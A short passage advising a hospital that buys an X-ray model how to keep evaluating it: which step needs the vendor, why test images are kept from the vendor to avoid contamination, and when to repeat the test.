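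A hospital that buys its model can do every step except step 5, which it would have to ask the vendor to run. The hospital should not share its test X-rays with the vendor, because training on them would make the next result meaningless. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model or the hospital installs a new scanner.
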